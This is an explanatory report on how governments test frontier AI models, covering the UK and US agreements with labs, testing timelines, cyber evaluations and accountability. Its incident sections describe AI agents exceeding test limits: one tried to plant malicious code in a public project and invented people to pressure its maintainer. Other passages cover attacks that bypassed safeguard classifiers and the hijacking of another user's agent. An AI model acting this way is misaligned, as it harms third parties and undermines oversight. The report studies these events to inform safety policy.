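The British memoranda are broader, and AISI's work is a small part of each. Ministers signed them on behalf of the science department. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mainly with public services, scientific research and support for start-ups. It has one clause on AISI, in which the two sides agree to continue their research collaboration. It does not mention that AISI had tested one of Anthropic's models before release the previous year.

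OpenAI made a looser commitment five months later. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of AI's capabilities and security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Altman signed it himself, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. His signature shows support from the top of the company, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to start the programme.

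The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes further. The company is to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information about economic effects, new security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum lasts 36 months, whereas the other two have no stated end date. Google LLC is the formal party, although Hassabis signed as head of the laboratory.

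The memorandum kept the word "priority" from Sunak's speech but dropped "early". This may make no practical difference, since Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023. But the company could wait until launch day to give access and still argue that it had kept to the memorandum.

The details that matter most to testers are probably in other documents. All three British memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, and the one with OpenAI refers to an existing partnership with AISI. The two sides may well have signed binding confidentiality agreements. None of the memoranda mentions logs, anonymous testers or classified questions, so the public can't tell whether the 2023 compromise still applies.

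The Microsoft partnership seems to be mainly about research methods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, does not mention access to unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in similar terms. Better methods help AISI test any company's models, but the announcement is weak evidence that AISI will see Microsoft's models before release.

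Other governments have begun to sign similar documents. In April, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic that records a "shared understanding and intent" to pursue the goals of Australia's national AI plan.

A memorandum without legal force still gives a new official or executive a document to cite, and a company would find it awkward to ignore one that its chief executive signed. But when the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, the published memoranda gave the institute nothing to enforce. The request was withdrawn by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

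### Setting the terms in advance

The United States has also tried to write standard terms, so that officials don't have to improvise them for each company as Britain did in 2023. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

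According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House's AI framework should set rules for when the government gets a model for up to 30 days before release. The rules should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk that an insider leaks or misuses the model. The framework should also identify "trusted partners" who will receive early access.

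The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The test measures advanced cyber abilities, and both the test and the threshold are classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release, so a developer can still decline to take part.

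Officials finished the framework in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it. Companies that have seen the text may know exactly how the government will protect their models and how long a test will last. The only figure made public is a 30-day maximum, which does not guarantee the testers any time.

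## Why does it matter to involve senior executives early?

Sunak went to the chief executives before his officials knew exactly what they needed, and then spent months settling the details. Governments have four reasons to approach executives before the details are settled. Senior leaders can permit things that their staff can't. Testers' findings are easier to act on before a company has settled a model's design and launch date. People who already know each other may act faster in an emergency. Executives also know what their companies are building well before the public does.

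The case for involving senior executives early rests on how frontier AI companies make decisions, a handful of episodes, and evidence from drug regulation that is only loosely comparable. No controlled study has compared AI companies whose leaders were approached early with similar companies whose leaders were approached late. Such a study would be hard to do because there are so few frontier companies, and most are already in touch with at least one government.

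### Who can hold up a release

Under guidelines that OpenAI announced in late 2023, Altman and his leadership team decide whether to release a new system, and the board can reverse their decision, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, says the committee can also "request delays of model releases" until the company has put certain protections in place (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

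Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision in its process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi describes one team evaluating the model, another criticising the evaluation, and a designated safety officer receiving the result, after which Amodei "decides whatever he wants". That phrase is a joke at Anthropic's expense, but the order of the steps is clear enough.

A chief executive can delay a launch, and a board may be able to as well, but the people who deal with government testers from day to day can't.

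An institute's finding can sometimes delay a model's release without anyone contacting senior executives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has added enough protection. It also lists government agencies among the bodies whose feedback may inform the company's assessments. A finding can delay release this way if OpenAI's own reviewers agree that the risk is too high. If they don't, an institute without legal powers can only try to persuade the executives and the board.

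Senior approval also matters for access and staff time. OpenAI limits access to its unreleased models to authorised personnel and monitors their use, so a researcher can't just lend a government tester an account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving outsiders deeper access safely takes staff time, and that the people who know how to do it may have none to spare. It suggests that companies appoint someone to coordinate each evaluation. A safety researcher can ask for a coordinator, but taking an engineer off a product launch to help probably requires an executive's decision.

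An executive's authority also has limits. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI access to new models before release, including companies whose leaders had promised Britain access. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that the administration had dropped the request. Shortly afterward, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

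### A worked example of release timing

Suppose an institute needs 14 days to test a model, the company needs 10 days to fix the problems the testers find, and the institute needs 5 more days to test the fixes. The whole cycle takes 29 days.

| Access before planned launch | Testing ends | Repair ends | Retesting ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 76 days before launch | 66 days before | 61 days before |
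| 30 days | 16 days before | 6 days before | 1 day before |
| 14 days | On launch day | 10 days after | 15 days after |
| 10 days | 4 days after | 14 days after | 19 days after |

If the institute gets access 30 days before launch, testing, repairs and retesting finish with one day to spare, and the chief executive doesn't have to do anything. If it gets access 10 days before, the company launches the model while the institute is still testing it. Only a delay ordered by senior executives can help then, and it has to last 19 days if the company wants to release a repaired and retested model. A company researcher can't order that delay, even if they agree with every finding.

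Even on the 30-day schedule, if the first repair fails, a second repair and retest take 15 days, and the work ends 14 days after the planned launch.

The table's first three rows match periods that officials and companies argued over in Washington in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft of President Trump's order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, a change that Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described as more favourable to industry. In the example, a 14-day period would give the government its results on the morning of the launch.

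The order can allow slightly more time than 30 days. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. Developers can also ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, so the first contact can come before the 30 days begin.

Testers have often had much less time than this. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Those four weeks cover only testing, and adding the repair and retesting periods from the example would bring the cycle to 43 days. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Sonnet 4.5.

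In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled more figures from public documents using an AI model and spot checks, so any single number needs some caution. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and finished three or four days before the launch. It had three working days to test Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments.

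METR had the longest recent period in the list, first receiving a version of GPT-5 four weeks before release. It shared preliminary results six days before release, which left too little time for a ten-day repair.

Testing can also start too early, while the company is still changing the model. But an early test can expose problems in what the model has learned while the company can still change the training. Late in the process, the company may be able to do little more than add a filter and hope that it works. A sensible schedule would probably include an early test and a shorter one of the final version. It is reasonable to expect that problems found early cost less to fix, but nobody seems to have published figures on how much AI companies save this way.

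A chief executive needn't take part in each of these tests. Once he has promised a fixed testing period for every major model, staff on both sides can plan around it. When models come out quickly, though, that period can take up much of the time between releases. By miclchen's dates, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. A 29-day cycle would have taken up about two-fifths of that gap.

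### Knowing each other before an emergency

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, so they already had contacts and a way of working. That probably saved time, although Anthropic may have chosen AISI mainly for its technical skill.

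Five months later, despite the same relationship, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. An existing relationship seems to speed up cooperation that both sides already want, but it can't be relied on to change a company's mind.

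An emergency could also start in the institute's own laboratory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 runs of its cyber tests over four days in July 2026, and that some agents reached real systems outside the test. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. If it had, it would have needed to reach people at the companies who could read the records and immediately cut off an agent. Those people are more likely to work in security than in the chief executive's office. The chief executive would matter if the response required withdrawing a product that customers were using.

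Meetings at the top can lead to this kind of contact. After President Biden met with four chief executives in May 2023, the companies themselves asked for another meeting about cybersecurity threats and good practice, which the White House hosted, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). This is a small piece of evidence, but it shows a general conversation among leaders leading to a more specific one within months.

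### What executives know in advance

Sunak told The New York Times that the executives he met in 2023 expected AI's growing abilities to have far-reaching effects on work and security, and that the speed of progress had surprised even them. Predictions of rapid progress meant more coming from people who had seen the unreleased models than they would have in a newspaper.

The most useful information for an institute is which models are coming, roughly when, and what they may be able to do. A short testing period leaves evaluators little time to design new tests, but early information can partly make up for this. If AISI learned in spring that a company expected its autumn model to direct laboratory equipment, it could build a suitable test before access began.

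Executives have a stake in their forecasts, however, and may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. Sunak's remark also suggests that the executives had failed to predict their own companies' progress. The chief executive knows more about the company's plans, such as the launch date, but researchers closer to the models may give more accurate answers about a particular ability. A government that talks only to the chief executive may miss the doubts of the people running the tests.

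### Early meetings in drug regulation

Drug regulation offers better data on early contact. Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must submit an investigational new drug (IND) application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can ask to meet with the agency first. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Pre-Investigational New Drug (IND) Meeting* advises that early contact with agency staff can help prevent a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from going ahead.

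*Pre-Investigational New Drug Meetings With the FDA* (2015) examined marketing applications submitted to the FDA's drug centre in fiscal years 2008 to 2012. The researchers checked whether each company had held a pre-IND meeting and read the minutes. The two sides mostly discussed manufacturing and safety, and FDA staff often added advice of their own. Drugs whose developers had held a meeting spent less time in clinical development, and the researchers thought that small companies with little regulatory experience might gain the most.

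For drugs approved from 2010 to 2012, clinical development was on average more than three years shorter when the developer had held a meeting, and six years shorter for rare-disease drugs. These figures come from FDA official Anne Pariser, quoted in BioCentury's *FDA* (2013).

Not all of that can be credited to the meetings. Companies chose whether to ask for one, and those that did may have been better organised or had more promising drugs. The samples also leave out every drug abandoned before its developer applied for approval. Among drugs approved in the same few years, those that took longer to develop started earlier. If meetings were less common then, these drugs would be less likely to have had one, even if the meetings made no difference.

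European figures on cancer drugs show how much companies that ask for early advice can differ from those that don't. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants for approval had sought scientific advice from the European regulator during development and 18 had not. Developers skipped it for 22% of small-molecule drugs, which are chemically synthesized, and 13% of biotechnology products. Most of the drugs developed without advice were not new in their class, so their makers could learn from earlier products. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore partly measure how novel the drugs were.

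The comparison with AI also fails in more basic ways. Drug developers have a strong reason to learn early what the FDA wants because it can stop a trial or refuse to approve a drug, and AISI has neither power. Drug developers also have years to use the advice, whereas Anthropic's two Opus models came out about ten weeks apart. Finally, the FDA studies measure success as faster development, but a safety institute may do its best work by slowing a release.

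These studies also contain little about executives. In the meetings, a company and the agency's reviewers discuss manufacturing and safety data, which are matters for specialists. *Adeno-Associated Virus Gene Therapy Development*, a guide for developers of gene therapies, describes early meetings as a way to start a relationship with the FDA's review team. The evidence from drugs supports early contact but doesn't specifically support involving senior executives.

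### Objections to starting at the top

Early promises tend to be vague, as Sunak's "early or priority access" was, though they may still let officials negotiate something better later. In 2024, AISI reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing after the agreement at Bletchley Park. But the three working days allowed for Opus 4.6 came more than two years after that agreement. Even with good relations, a company may never commit to a number of days unless someone asks the chief executive for one. The best time to ask is probably the first meeting, when the company has no launch to protect.

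Promises also depend on people who may leave office or change their minds. Sunak left office within 14 months of the Downing Street meeting. Specialists inside the companies also move on, sometimes sooner than their bosses. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, in July 2024 without a public announcement, and his successor later stepped down, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still held senior posts at their companies in 2026, although OpenAI's board had removed Altman for a few days in November 2023. Turnover therefore gives institutes a reason to build relationships at several levels, but little reason to avoid chief executives.

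A law would protect AISI's access better than any relationship with a company's leaders. TIME reported that the Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending voluntary testing, though he declined to rule out legislation. Until Parliament passes such a law, AISI has to work with whoever runs each company.

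A third worry is that meeting a president or prime minister may give a company credibility it hasn't earned. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met technology leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If that is a fair summary, the companies gained a public show of trust in return for supervising themselves. By mid-October, as Conner noted, the administration still hadn't published its testing framework, so the public couldn't compare the companies' conduct with what they had agreed to.

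Governments can reduce this risk by announcing less on the day and reporting more afterwards. They could publish the date on which testers received each model, how long they had to test it, and whether the company fixed the problems they found, without revealing how anyone broke a safeguard. Companies would then earn credit for what they delivered. Britain and the United States disclose some of this information for some models, but not routinely.

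For most of an institute's work, working-level ties matter more than ties to executives, and this is the strongest objection to involving executives early. Testers and company researchers find and fix the flaws, and the drug studies concern contact between specialists. The exception is a serious finding close to a launch, when an engineer at the company can agree that the model needs more work but can't change the date. An institute that waits until then to meet the executives will have to ask people it doesn't know for a costly delay.

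People with working-level experience can also move into senior positions. Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at CAISI who had worked on testing frontier models there and at its predecessor, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the company. The foundation announced that he would also sit on Kolter's safety committee, where he will help decide whether to ask for a delay.

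## Which safety work falls to companies, and what do governments check?

Frontier AI companies do nearly all the safety work on their own models. They train the models, build the safeguards, run most of the tests and choose the release date. Safety institutes check parts of this work, mostly by testing a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities and by trying to bypass its safeguards. Outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR and the start-up Apollo Research run some of the same checks.

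In Britain and the United States, where companies decide how far to cooperate, the tasks divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Who else could | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and safety research | Companies, with some research by institutes and universities | More outside researchers, if companies gave them deeper access | Repeat a company's training to check its claims |
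| Safeguards | Companies build them; AISI and CAISI attack them | Private security firms | Set a minimum strength that every company must meet |
| Internal testing | Companies | Outside evaluators based inside the company, as METR's now are at Anthropic | Publish the full results |
| Release decisions | Chief executives, sometimes with a board committee | A regulator with legal powers | Make a company wait for an institute's results |
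| Outside testing | AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research | Other countries' institutes | Certify that a model is safe |
| Comparison across companies | AISI and CAISI, using the models they can get | Any evaluator with equal access to every company | Run the hardest tests on every leading model |
| Tests needing secret knowledge | American government evaluators | AISI and the British security agencies, on a secure enough system | Publish enough for outsiders to check the results |
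| Incident reporting | Companies; AISI for its own tests | An official accident investigator | Search every company's records for incidents it missed |
| Advice to ministers | Institutes; companies also make their own case | Independent scientists | Tell ministers, from first-hand knowledge, how each company trains its best models |

AISI does research as well as testing. Its Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. According to AISI, by February 2026 the project had £27 million from AISI and its partners and a first group of 60 projects. AISI's staff have also tried to get past the internal monitors that companies use on their own AI agents. But AISI can't train a frontier model, so it can't find out for itself whether a different training method would have made one safer.

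Companies do a lot of safety work before government testers get access to a model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use, and monitoring of the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning. Staff and outside testers also tried to break the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote and scored the test, so the figures are better evidence of improvement than of how the model would withstand an attacker with new ideas.

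### Why the work is split this way

The companies have the model weights, the computers and most of the people who know how to use them. If a tester finds that a safeguard fails, only the company can retrain the model, change the filter or switch off the feature. Governments have mostly accepted that arrangement, and President Trump's voluntary pact with the companies relies on them to police themselves.

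Jade Leung argues for a government role because she sees governments as the only really legitimate source of decisions that affect everyone. "You really want a public-interest body that is genuinely representing people," she told TIME. Sunak told The New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." In practice, companies still make these decisions, and the institute gives ministers a basis for judging whether to step in.

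Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Anthropic credits governments with "deep expertise in national security areas" such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. CEPA also points to the institutes' access to security information. Someone who knows how real weapons programmes have failed can judge whether a model's advice would have helped them, which a company's own biologist may have to guess.

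The third reason is commercial. TIME noted that before AISI existed, this kind of testing was possible only inside companies, which had a market incentive to continue regardless of the results. A government has its own reasons to want AI companies to do well, but it doesn't lose a product launch when a test goes badly.

The weakness of this split is that government testers, who have no commercial interest in a model, may have access to it for only a few days, while the people who know it best work for the company that wants to sell it.

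### Why AISI can find dangers but cannot certify safety

Evaluation methods are still too weak to rule out every risk, as Geoffrey Irving told TIME. Greater confidence would take far more resources and deeper access.

Testing is difficult partly because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack, though one success proves that it can. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every 20 attempts. Testers who run it ten times have about a 60% chance of seeing only failures (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599), while an attacker who runs it 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

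Running the test more times would reduce the role of luck, but it wouldn't help with a poor prompt or a model that recognises it is being tested. Testers also can't check for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Test, report, repair, retest

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of about a year's work with AISI and CAISI. These accounts are the best public description of what happens after a tester finds a problem. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as both teaching governments about the risks and helping companies strengthen their systems.

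OpenAI gave AISI's testers much more access than a customer gets for their work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. They received prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that watch for misuse. They could also read those monitoring models' reasoning, according to the lawyer Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A tester who can read that reasoning can often work out why a safeguard missed something, which makes the report more useful to the engineers who have to fix the safeguard.

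AISI worked with OpenAI on these safeguards between May and August 2025, focusing on biological misuse. AISI found at least a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained the classifiers that pick out dangerous requests.

CAISI's testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent's ordinary computer security. At first, OpenAI's engineers thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known type of attack and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. According to Whittaker, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good argument for outside testers, since OpenAI's engineers had overestimated their own protections.

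AISI and CAISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found a general attack that got past the safeguards and could evade standard detection tools. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic considered the problem severe enough to restructure its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. Anthropic also concluded that giving government testers deeper access helps them find more sophisticated flaws.

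Retesting is the least publicly documented part of this work. Whittaker describes AISI's work with OpenAI as iterative, so the testers did test again after repairs, but the accounts don't give a result for each repair. OpenAI says it now checks new models against the attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds. That should catch an old flaw if it returns, but attackers also find new ones. In 2026, well after the repairs of 2025, The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

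Both companies were also describing flaws they had dealt with. Neither had much reason to publicise one that it had decided to live with.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two main ways. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having the model find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden data. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where the model has to link dozens of steps together, as a real intruder would.

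AISI used both on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve the results.

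The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say how the model would do against good defences.

Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment. In AISI's tests a month later, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

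AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. An estimate that needs two corrections in half a year is not much use for planning, but both times it had understated how fast models were improving.

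Anthropic (2026) had already published its own test results, describing "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Some sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating to promote its product. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. AISI's figures were valuable in this dispute because its testers had no stake in Anthropic's sales. They played no part in settling whether to release the model, since Anthropic had announced its decision before AISI published anything.

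### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

After Mythos Preview, AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on computer security, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the model to find, and its network followed many practices security experts recommend.

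AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
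| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

As in April, nobody was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions probably made the break-in easier, though GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

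OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability against thresholds that it sets itself, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and later said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. This is useful confirmation, but it covers only the rating. OpenAI also chose where to put the threshold and which safeguards would make a "Critical" model fit to sell. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, so the test couldn't show whether those safeguards were good enough.

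A public body could set the thresholds instead. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI was defining the levels of AI ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter rules. Britain has no such rules yet.

The public also learned of the GPT-6 Astra result late. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and AISI published its findings on 1 December. AISI may have told OpenAI or ministers sooner.

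Private testers had already found a large improvement. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its elite ones. These results suggest that there are systems the model can't break into, though AISI's perfect scores alone might give the opposite impression. It helps to have several evaluators with different tests, because a test that a model solves every time can't show what more the model can do.

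The Zero Energy results published so far cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models too. Until it does, nobody can say whether Anthropic's or Google's best models would do as well. A company would struggle to make that comparison itself, because its rivals have no reason to give it access to their models with the safeguards off. An institute can make the comparison if every company cooperates.

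Openly published models are easier to compare because AISI can download them. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No single company has much reason to produce this kind of finding, but ministers need it because it shows how long they have before an ability that one company keeps behind safeguards becomes available to anyone.

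### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testing a model with its safeguards off is itself risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in its July 2026 cyber tests came to act against real people and organisations.

AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the companies' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

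Nine of the ten runs that went wrong used Mythos 5, or about one in five of the 43 runs AISI did with that model. The tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

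AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July. But the agents had begun acting three days earlier, and AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

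AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow, and that the outcome had depended on someone being alert. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and said it would add monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also based a new evaluation on the accident. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

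The incident makes it harder to assume that government inspectors are more careful than the companies they check. A company that lends a government an unprotected model has to trust the government's security, and after July executives can fairly question it. But AISI published the details, including its own mistakes, a week after finding the problem.

Companies have had similar accidents, which they mostly investigate themselves. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was set up wrongly. Anthropic found the cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

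That search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records to share with METR, so the outside review helped even before it began. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, including Claude's judgement when searching for its own developer's failures.

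The company also chose how to explain the incidents, and its explanation changed. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that letter. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The difference matters to a regulator because correcting a network setting would fix only the security problem.

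### METR's reviews and the missing evidence

AISI and Anthropic both asked METR to independently review their incidents. METR had also been examining Anthropic's broader safety claims, so much of the outside checking now depends on one non-profit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from several less severe kinds. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

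METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

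If the reviewers are right, the reassurance will fade as the models improve. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it but made no cuts. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording but kept all their conclusions.

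By then METR had better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company equipment, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI had sped up the company's research, discloses that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

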